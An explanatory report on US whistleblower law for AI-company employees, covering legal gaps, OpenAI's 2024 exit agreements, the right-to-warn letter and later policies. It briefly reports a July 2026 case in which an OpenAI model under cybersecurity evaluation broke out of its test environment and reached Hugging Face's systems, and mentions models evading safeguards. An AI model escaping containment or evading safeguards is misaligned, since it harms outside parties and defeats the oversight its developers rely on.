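# Cross-ideological support for whistleblower protections at AI developers

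## What do whistleblower laws protect, and where do they leave AI employees uncovered?

Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger they learned of on the job. The punishment, which lawyers call retaliation, may be dismissal, demotion, threats or loss of pay. Since 2024, a campaign has grown in the United States for protections specifically for people who work at AI developers, the companies that build systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its supporters include progressives and conservatives, people who fear catastrophe from advanced AI, critics of the industry, and some people who oppose most other AI regulation. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bipartisan federal bill in May 2025, and California enacted a narrower law that September.

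The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, gives the usual reason for singling out AI: the technology changes fast and few people outside the companies understand it, so employees can detect risks much better than a regulator could. Governments can also learn of such risks through outside audits, safety evaluations before release and incident reports, but *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) observed that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory. The government therefore depends a good deal on employees to report risks, and whether they can do so safely has depended on general laws that legislators wrote with other industries in mind.

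### The elements of a protection

A whistleblower law covers only reports that meet its conditions. Lawyers call these reports protected disclosures. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) explains that the 1989 act, the main law for federal civil servants, protects against retaliation only when a case satisfies certain elements. Other statutes also require certain elements, which vary from law to law. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards*, a checklist for congressional staff who work on such laws, describes a strong version of each element.

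Whistleblower laws typically cover current and former employees, and some extend to job applicants, interns and volunteers. They often omit contractors, which matters more in AI than it might elsewhere. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of the 2025 California law, notes that AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). A law limited to employees therefore leaves out some of the people hired to look for dangers in AI models.

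Protection also depends on what the worker reports. The Ombuds' checklist includes violations of any law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The last item applies even if nobody has broken a law, and much of the argument over AI whistleblowers concerns it. Whatever the subject, the law usually protects a mistaken report under the standard of reasonable belief, which asks whether a reasonable person with the same information could have believed it.

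Whether a statute protects a worker can depend on whether she tells a manager, a regulator, a member of Congress or a newspaper. According to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, some federal laws protect only disclosures to bodies such as Congress or an inspector general, while others protect disclosures to the public. An engineer who reports to a recipient the law doesn't cover can lose her protection even if everything she reported was true and serious.

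Statutes also define which acts count as retaliation. Dismissal nearly always counts, but shorter suspensions may not. Most laws deal with what an employer does to a person's job, and the same Ombuds paper describes several tactics that generally fall outside the definition, including retaliatory investigations, defamation suits and publishing a whistleblower's private details online.

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so a case often depends on who has to prove what. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right. Under the stronger statutes, the worker first has to show, on the balance of the evidence, that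 the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Weaker statutes use a "but for" test, under which the worker must prove that she would still have the job if she had not made the report. If a company fires someone partly for a report and partly for poor attendance, the stronger statutes require the company to prove that it would have fired her for attendance alone, while the weaker ones require her to prove that it would not have.

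Depending on the law, a worker who wins a claim may get her job back, lost wages, compensation for other harm and her legal costs. According to the Ombuds, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act prohibits retaliation but gives victims no way to seek relief. Deadlines for bringing a claim range from 30 days under workplace-safety law to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act.

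### The patchwork

No single federal statute protects whistleblowers across the private sector. Congress has legislated one industry at a time, often after a disaster. In finance, the collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the 2008 crisis led to Dodd-Frank, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, lists other laws, including protections for nuclear workers in 1978 and airline workers in 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law* covers 19 federal statutes but is not exhaustive.

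The technology industry has no whistleblower statute of its own. Its employees can use laws that apply across industries when the subject fits, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act, one of two examples the House Ombuds gives. The Act covers most private employers. According to *Retaliation Protection by Subject*, a page from OSHA, the federal agency that enforces the Act, workers may complain about occupational hazards, ask for safety information and report injuries. The procedure for retaliation complaints is among the weakest in federal law. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2021) lists a 30-day deadline, a "but for" burden of proof, and no right for the worker to move a stalled complaint to federal court. The Act's focus on workplace safety also doesn't fit most fears about AI, which concern harm to the public rather than to employees at work.

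The other example, Sarbanes-Oxley, may protect employees of publicly traded companies with AI products if their disclosure involves securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. More AI workers are now employed by publicly traded companies. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing of November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But these workers' disclosures must still involve one of the listed violations. Luskin adds that Dodd-Frank can help where a company breaks securities law in marketing its technology or soliciting investors. An employee may therefore have a claim under these laws if she knows that her company has lied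 to shareholders about a model's safety, but she probably has none if the company has told them nothing about the model, even if it is dangerous.

State law fills some of the gaps. Bullock and Arnold consider California's general whistleblower statute, California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2021), the most important protection that employees of the leading AI companies had before any AI-specific law. It applies in every industry and protects employees who report to a public agency or the police, to someone above them at work, or to a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in an illegal act, and those whose employer merely suspects that they have made a report or are about to make one. California Labor Code's *§ 1102.6* provides the favourable two-step burden of proof. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's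 workplace notice, *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, lists reinstatement and lost wages among the remedies, and a court may add legal fees. The civil penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers no deterrent to a company with revenue above $500 million.

### Dangers that break no law

Section 1102.5 protects AI employees only when they report certain kinds of information. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The Labor Commissioner's notice adds unsafe conditions in the employee's own workplace, but not dangers to people outside it.

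The reasonable-belief standard does not close this gap. It protects an employee who reasonably but mistakenly thought her company was breaking the law, but not one who thinks the conduct is dangerous and knows it is probably legal. The second case is realistic in AI because legislators have so far regulated little of what developers do. Bullock and Arnold compare the situation to that of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts decided whether it was lawful, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not settle their legality until 2005.

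Bullock and Arnold also offer a hypothetical about an AI company. The company's own evaluation finds that users could get round a new model's restrictions and have it plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its employees believe anyone could easily circumvent, misstates the test results in public, and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold think that a resourceful prosecutor might secure a conviction after a disaster, since American criminal law contains some very broad offences. Before a disaster, it is highly uncertain whether the company's conduct is illegal. On their reading, it is also highly uncertain whether the law would protect an employee who takes the results in confidence to a government agency. She would risk her job without knowing how a court would later classify conduct that no court had yet considered.

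Some whistleblower laws already protect reports of danger, so these gaps are not inherent in whistleblower law. Federal law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" and railroad workers who report "a hazardous safety or security condition". Some states extend similar protection to workers in general, although the sources disagree about how many. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of legal violations. AIWI counts a few such exceptions, and LawAI's comments on proposed legislation support that larger count by quoting an Illinois statute that protects a good-faith belief in a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". California is not among these states on either count, and two people doing identical work for the same developer can have different protection depending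 on which state's law governs their employment.

The gap also changes as legislatures pass new laws. Once a law requires developers to publish and follow a safety plan, for instance, departing from the plan is illegal, and section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports it. LawAI describes this effect of California's 2025 law. Before such duties existed, there were very few rules that an employee could accuse a developer of breaking.

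### Contracts of silence

Two kinds of contract make employees' position worse. A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, forbids an employee from revealing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her from criticising the company, even if she relies only on public facts. An NDA would stop a former employee from publishing an internal test result, but it would take a non-disparagement agreement to stop her from calling the company reckless based on its own press releases. OpenAI's exit paperwork, which became a public controversy in May 2024, combined very broad versions of both.

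Ordinary NDAs legitimately protect AI companies' trade secrets, which competitors and foreign governments would like to have. But some are worded so broadly that they also cover a warning to a regulator. Bullock and Arnold think a court might well refuse to enforce such a clause against a genuine whistleblower, under state common law or an existing whistleblower statute. But an employee has to decide before any court has ruled, and the prospect of being sued by a very large company can be enough to keep her quiet, even if she would eventually win. Anti-retaliation laws mostly cover actions affecting her job, and the House Ombuds notes that they generally do not cover a civil suit against a whistleblower. If the danger she reports is legal, there may also be no statute that clearly overrides the NDA.

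Existing law limits confidentiality agreements in places. The clearest limit is SEC Rule 21F-17, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. It forbids any person to impede someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. There is an exception for certain information related to the legal representation of a client. Nothing in the rule's text confines it to companies listed on a stock exchange. The National Law Review's *Still more whether SEC exceeded its authority adopting Rule 21F-17* reports that a federal court in New York rejected the argument that the SEC had exceeded its authority by writing the rule so broadly. However, the rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities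 violations.

California's limit covers more subjects but has its own weaknesses. California Labor Code *§ 1102.5* forbids an employer to adopt or enforce any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents an employee from reporting a violation, and its latest amendment, in force since January 2024, kept those words. The phrase does not mention contracts, and Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, treats the 2025 law's addition of contracts as a real improvement. The 2021 text also exempts an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. A developer could try to describe the results of an unreleased model's safety tests as trade secrets, and an employee cannot be sure in advance that the attempt would fail. Like the rest of the section, the ban covers only reports of illegality.

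### An engineer's case

An example shows how these rules combine. An engineer in California is employed by a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable models. She learns that a model under test can reach computer systems outside the company, and she believes the safeguards against this are inadequate. She can't identify any law the company has broken. She reports the problem to her manager and then to a federal agency, and the company fires her.

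Something close to the danger she fears happened later, in July 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it would have been unclear whether the law protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told the government.

The engineer has little chance of protection under the laws that predate any AI-specific statute. The Whistleblower Protection Act's standard would suit her case, but the act covers federal employees and she works for a private company. The nuclear, aviation and railroad statutes cover other industries. Workplace-safety law does not cover her concern because the model threatens strangers' computers, not the people at her office. Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank would require a link to securities law,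 such as a false statement to investors about the model's security, and she knows of none.

Section 1102.5 comes closest to protecting her. She is an employee, she reported to two recipients the statute covers, and dismissal is plainly retaliation. She could probably show from the timing that her report contributed to it. But her claim fails, or at least becomes very doubtful, because of what she reported. Her lawyer would have to look for a law that the company might have violated, and American criminal law is broad enough that there could be one. The argument would be easier if the model had already broken into somebody's systems, as OpenAI's did, so reporting while the harm was still avoidable weakens her legal position.

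An employee fired for disclosing a serious risk might also sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim that judges developed outside the statutes. Gantt thinks she could win, but he also writes that existing statutory and common law generally covers only reports of legal violations. She would therefore face the same obstacle as under the statutes if the risk she disclosed broke no law. Even a good chance of damages years later is a weak incentive to speak up now.

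She would have a stronger but still uncertain case in New York or Illinois, where she would have to persuade a court that the danger was substantial and specific. A test log of the model contacting an outside server would help her much more than a general worry about what future models might do.

An AI employee who is dismissed is still bound by her NDA. If she later suspects that the company misled investors about its model, she can report that to the SEC, and SEC Rule 21F-17 bars the company from threatening to enforce the NDA over the report. The rule does not cover disclosures to other agencies, so if she wants to tell one how the model reaches outside systems, she has to guess whether a court would enforce the NDA.

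## What happened at OpenAI in 2024, and what did the right-to-warn letter ask for?

Before May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. These terms were much harsher than an ordinary NDA. The news site Vox revealed them in May, and OpenAI withdrew them within a week. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking developers to let their staff warn others about risks.

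### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in shares of the company, which vest, or become the employee's own, on a schedule set in the contract. People at start-ups tend to think of vested equity like salary already in the bank, and it can be worth far more than their salary. OpenAI was valued at about $80 billion at the time, and Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, estimated that a departing employee's vested equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

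OpenAI sent departing employees a separation letter. In the copy that Vox published, the company wrote that anyone with vested equity had to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep that equity. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's version also contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause and a non-disclosure clause that prohibited even acknowledging that the agreement existed. In exchange, the company offered only equity that employees had already earned, and they could still lose it if they signed and later broke the agreement.

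OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to review their exit documents. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing could affect his equity, and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

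Most departing employees signed. One who consulted a lawyer instead received a different threat, that he would be excluded from future tender offers. Because OpenAI was a private company, employees could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for these occasional sales, which the company arranged. A former employee who was excluded would still own the equity but might never be able to sell it. The founding documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity gave the company complete discretion over who could sell. They also allowed it to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

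The secrecy clause kept outsiders from knowing about any of this. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in the same week of May 2024, and Leike's first public explanation was just "I resigned." He gave his reasons a few days later, but Piper found that former employees were generally not talking. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had signed away the right to make them.

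### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems generally smarter than humans. According to his later statement, which the AI blogger Zvi reproduces in *OpenAI #8*, the exit paperwork and his correspondence with the company made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused to sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

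Piper described what Kokotajlo gave up as probably a huge sum but did not give a figure. For comparison, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a colleague whom OpenAI fired that same spring, said he turned down close to a million dollars in equity because he would not sign the exit documents. OpenAI was offering Aschenbrenner equity that had not yet vested, whereas Kokotajlo risked losing equity he already owned.

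Kokotajlo got his equity back, according to Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented him and ten other OpenAI employees without charge.

### OpenAI's retreat

After Piper published the first report on Friday 17 May, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

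Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and repeated that the company had never used it. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." In a message to staff that later leaked, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

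Vox published many of the documents on 22 May, which made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed the separation letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that banned criticism. Altman's signature was on the holding company's founding documents, dated 10 April 2023, which allowed the company to take back vested equity. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether this contradicted his statement.

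Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. They show that he approved the company's power to cancel equity. They don't prove that he had read those clauses or knew staff were using them to pressure people who left, though a clause this unusual would be easy to notice. Kwon's position is weaker because he signed the letter that made the threat. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how far he was involved, according to Fortune (2025). This is one person's allegation, made in support of a brief that former OpenAI employees filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

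OpenAI has consistently said that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and Vox accepted that this could be technically true. Kokotajlo's case fits that claim. He resigned in April, so his 60 days would have ended after 23 May, and by then OpenAI had withdrawn the threat. But the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never acted on it.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its standard exit paperwork. It said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from that paperwork and release former staff from existing clauses, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also bars the company from criticising the employee. Piper believed that Sutskever had such an agreement,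 and that Anthropic's leaders, several of whom used to work at OpenAI, probably did too.

The message seems to have reached most of its intended recipients. In comments Zvi collected, Piper said she knew of nobody who signed after 2019 and did not receive it, apart from those with mutual clauses. People who signed before 2019 did not always hear from the company, but it released them if they asked.

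Some doubts remained about how far the message released former employees from their agreements. William Saunders, a former employee, quoted wording that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received an email that released him from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on mentioning the agreement, so he had to ask permission to tell anyone that he was free to speak. Beth Barnes, a former employee who was by then at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, pointed out that any change to her agreement needed both parties' signatures, so she was unsure of an email's legal effect. Her lawyers had told her, however, that the original agreement was probably unenforceable anyway.

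OpenAI also kept control over when former employees could sell their equity. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not "expect that to change", but it stopped short of promising this. CNBC found that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former employees with most of their wealth in OpenAI equity therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

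The confidentiality agreements also remained in place. Barnes thought they had restrained criticism more than the non-disparagement clause had, because most serious criticism draws on what the critic saw inside the company. She also mentioned informal pressures, such as the risk that a company would stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends there. When Barnes signed, she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that companies would trust her with confidential information, and she was not worried about losing money.

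### The letter of 4 June 2024

Twelve days after OpenAI's message, the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, prominent AI researchers who have warned of extreme risks from AI, endorsed the letter.

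Hilton and colleagues reasoned that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and dangers of their systems, have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and need to tell governments only a little and the public nothing. As long as governments do not oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements allow employees to complain only to the companies that may be causing the problem, and whistleblower law concentrates on illegal activity when many of the risks are not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

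1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let them raise concerns with the same bodies or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
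4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories attached two conditions to the commitment on confidential information: employees should release no more of it than necessary, and once an adequate anonymous process existed, they should try it before going public. Until then, the signatories wanted employees to remain free to go public.

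The letter asked only for voluntary promises from companies, not for a law. Lessig urged companies to adopt its principles, but he also noted that employees already have a right to report illegal activity, so regulating dangerous conduct would let them safely report more of it.

Jacob Hilton and his fellow signatories listed dangers ranging from the entrenchment of existing inequalities, through manipulation and misinformation, to a loss of control over autonomous AI systems that might result in human extinction. People who worry about one of these often think the others get too much attention. The four principles did not require them to settle that dispute, because an employee needs much the same protection whether she has seen evidence of discrimination or of a model evading its safeguards. This breadth was partly deliberate. Hilton hoped for support from researchers on fairness and accountability,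 advocates of open-source AI and people concerned about catastrophic risk, and he did not think the problem was "specific to any one flavor of risk or harm".

Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and previously at Anthropic, signed the letter even though he had nothing he wanted to warn about at either company. He wanted to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

### Reactions to the letter

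OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would continue to engage with governments and civil society. Her statement addressed none of the four principles. Google declined to comment.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, gave a fuller answer in posts that Zvi quotes. Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form. But he objected to letting individual safety staff decide when to disclose confidential information, as the letter would, because he thought such disclosures could be outright dangerous. He described an informal bargain in which company leaders let employees talk publicly about the risks of AGI as long as they kept company secrets. He argued that if safety staff claimed a right to break that bargain, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and they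 would learn less about the risks they were supposed to prevent. He would have preferred that the letter ask only for freedom to discuss risks without using confidential material.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that this had not been her experience. Colleagues included her in discussions of product launches, knowing she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But her reply was about objections employees raise inside the company, and Achiam was mostly worried about disclosures outside it.

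As Zvi summarises the explanations by Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, the signatories included the commitment that Achiam disliked because they wanted companies to create a reporting process that people would use. They expected that companies wouldn't do this without consequences for failing to. The letter doesn't say who decides whether a process is inadequate or has failed, so in practice the employee would have to decide, at least at first. Zvi supported the other principles but thought this one went too far. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, but considered it highly reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blacklist people for raising an alarm. The wider dispute about public disclosure has continued in the debates over legislation.

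Others noticed how little the signatories alleged. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. It predicted that people who already feared AI would find the letter encouraging, while sceptics would see another vague warning without evidence. As Platformer acknowledged, the signatories' confidentiality agreements could explain the lack of detail, since OpenAI had withdrawn only the ban on criticism. But people with nothing serious to disclose would have sounded much the same, so the vagueness is weak evidence either way.

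Aschenbrenner did make specific allegations on the same day, about being punished for using an internal channel. He said that after a major security incident he sent OpenAI's board a memo about weak protection against espionage, and that human resources gave him a formal warning for it. By his account, when the company later fired him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked information. Zvi found Aschenbrenner's story persuasive but noted that it was only one side.

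### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the dispute shifted from employees' right to criticise OpenAI to their right to speak to the government. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, the *Washington Post* reported on 14 July that it had obtained a letter from whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have penalised workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, and that the agreements made workers waive their right to federal whistleblower payments. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI insisted that its policy was never intended to prevent such reports.

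These allegations fall under SEC Rule 21F-17, which bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from communicating with the SEC. Being a private company did not clearly exempt OpenAI, and it could have broken the rule by threatening to enforce such an agreement, even if it never enforced one.

The complaint was a request for an investigation and did not establish that OpenAI had broken the law. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a complaint has led to one. That summer, members of Congress also wrote to OpenAI about its agreements.

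### What developers have changed since

In addition to the changes it made in May 2024, OpenAI dropped a clause from the agreements employees signed when they joined. Hilton had criticised the clause, which put employees' vested equity at risk if the company fired them for "cause", including a breach of confidentiality.

Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. Its cofounder McCandlish did not deny that the company had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, but wrote that it had never tied them to vested equity. Anyone who had signed one was now free to say so. Anthropic did not cancel the agreements, and said it would keep honouring its obligations under them.

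Developers have been slower to publish their policies on internal reporting. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to do so. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed managers, human resources, the legal team and an anonymous "Integrity Line" as channels for reports. The line had existed since April 2024, before the first news reports about the exit agreements. Transformer said the policy offered few specific guarantees and wondered how much of it was public relations, given the earlier row.

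In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, scored the whistleblowing policies of eight developers. The table gives some results from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), in which the highest mark for any single item was 10.

| Developer | Overall average | Ease of access to the policy | Range of people protected |
|---|---|---|---|
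| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 10 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 0 | 10 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 8 | 2 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

The three leading companies got similar averages for different reasons. OpenAI had published its policy, but it covered few kinds of people. Anthropic had not published its policy, which covered many more. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic described its protections in the institute's survey and said it planned to share more soon. When the public cannot read a policy, its score depends partly on what the company says about itself.

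Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, but it covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reported in January that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published theirs. AIWI had campaigned for developers to publish their policies, and The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

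On 12 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a new version of its policy, which had grown from three pages to 13. The most important addition is a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", which OpenAI (2026) defines in the policy as good-faith concerns that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. The concern need not involve anything illegal. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that the matter requires more attention, and she may go to an outside authority without telling the company first. On paper, this covers most of what California's general whistleblower statute leaves out, including an engineer's report of a serious danger that breaks no law.

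The new policy still gives employees less than the letter of June 2024 asked for. Anonymous reports go to OpenAI's compliance team, which may pass a safety concern to a committee of the board, but the signatories wanted direct access to the board and to an independent organisation. The policy mentions former employees only in an appendix on European law. It does not protect disclosures to the public, though it notes that European law might in limited circumstances, and it lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct. OpenAI says it continues to forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites its technology's importance to national security.

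AIWI, which had sent OpenAI criticisms of the old version, found that the new one significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. It called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. It also found that the policy gives employees no way to appeal the outcome of a review and lacks some commitments that California's 2025 law requires, such as monthly updates to the person who made a report.

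AIWI's most basic criticism of the policy is that employees may be unable to enforce it. Internal policies do not create legal rights unless they say so explicitly, and American technology companies usually employ people "at will", so they can dismiss them for almost any reason. If OpenAI punished an employee for raising a safety concern, she would probably still need a statute that covered her report. OpenAI published the new policy in the same month that it dismissed the senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The policy prohibits retaliation for such objections but provides no independent body that could establish why she lost her job.

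## Why do people who disagree about AI support the same protections?

Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's agreements with its staff on 1 August 2024. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, wrote to Altman on the same subject. The three legislators relied on much of the same evidence, including the June open letter and the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC. They all wanted to know whether OpenAI's employees could safely speak to the government, but for different reasons.

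### Progressives

Warren and Trahan's main charge was that OpenAI's leaders had put profit ahead of safety and kept employees from warning anyone about it. Their letter (Senator Warren's office, 2024) gave several examples, including the Bing test that Kokotajlo had complained about, which Microsoft ran in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this but had since withdrawn the denial. Warren and Trahan also observed that OpenAI's employees seemed to have raised safety concerns publicly only after a product was out.

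Much of the letter concerned conflicts of interest that could also arise at a bank or a drug company. Altman's private investments were worth at least $2.8 billion and included a growing number of start-ups that did business with OpenAI. He controlled 7.6% of Reddit, and when OpenAI announced a deal to train its models on Reddit's content, the share price rose 10.5% and his stake gained $69 million. He had also put more than $1 million into RainAI, a chip developer from which OpenAI later agreed in principle to buy $51 million of chips. Warren and Trahan thought these interests might strengthen his incentive to release products quickly, whatever the risk. An employee who reported such a conflict would be exposing a familiar kind of corporate misconduct, which would matter even if the product turned out to be harmless.

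Warren and Trahan called whistleblower protections "vital tools in combatting corporate misconduct" and cited bills they had introduced to protect people who report to the SEC or the Federal Trade Commission. They asked how many reports OpenAI's Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had penalised anyone who used it. They also asked whether the employee handbook, which allowed reports to government agencies, or an employee's NDA would prevail if the two conflicted.

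Other progressives came to the subject through civil rights and labour. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, put some whistleblower provisions in his AI Civil Rights Act in autumn 2024, as Hansen reported for the news site MeriTalk, but the bill never left committee. In 2025 the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, and 21 other groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for Grassley's bill to support it, according to Grassley's office.

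### Conservatives

Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI only three questions, mostly about access to the government. He asked whether the company had removed the restrictive terms from its agreements, how many employees had asked it since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities and whether it had allowed each disclosure, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. Even one request for permission would suggest that an employee thought she needed it to report to the government.

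Grassley told Altman that he had objected to restrictive NDAs for over a decade, since long before ChatGPT, and the earlier examples he cited came from government. In 2014, for instance, he complained that federal agencies were failing to implement an "anti-gag" provision of whistleblower law. He thinks Congress cannot oversee agencies or companies whose employees are afraid to talk to lawmakers.

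Senator Grassley made a more openly conservative case in a June 2025 interview that his office published. He described whistleblowers as patriotic Americans who want the government to obey the law and spend taxpayers' money as Congress intended. He called NDAs that keep people from coming to Congress a violation of free speech. He also said a supporter of free enterprise could back the bill because government is "legitimately a referee" in a free market and companies would keep their right to confidentiality. He said the bill was not about "upending any non-disclosure agreements", which is true of ordinary terms protecting trade secrets. But as Bullock and Arnold point out, no contract could waive the rights the bill creates, so it would override an NDA to the extent that the NDA blocked a protected report.

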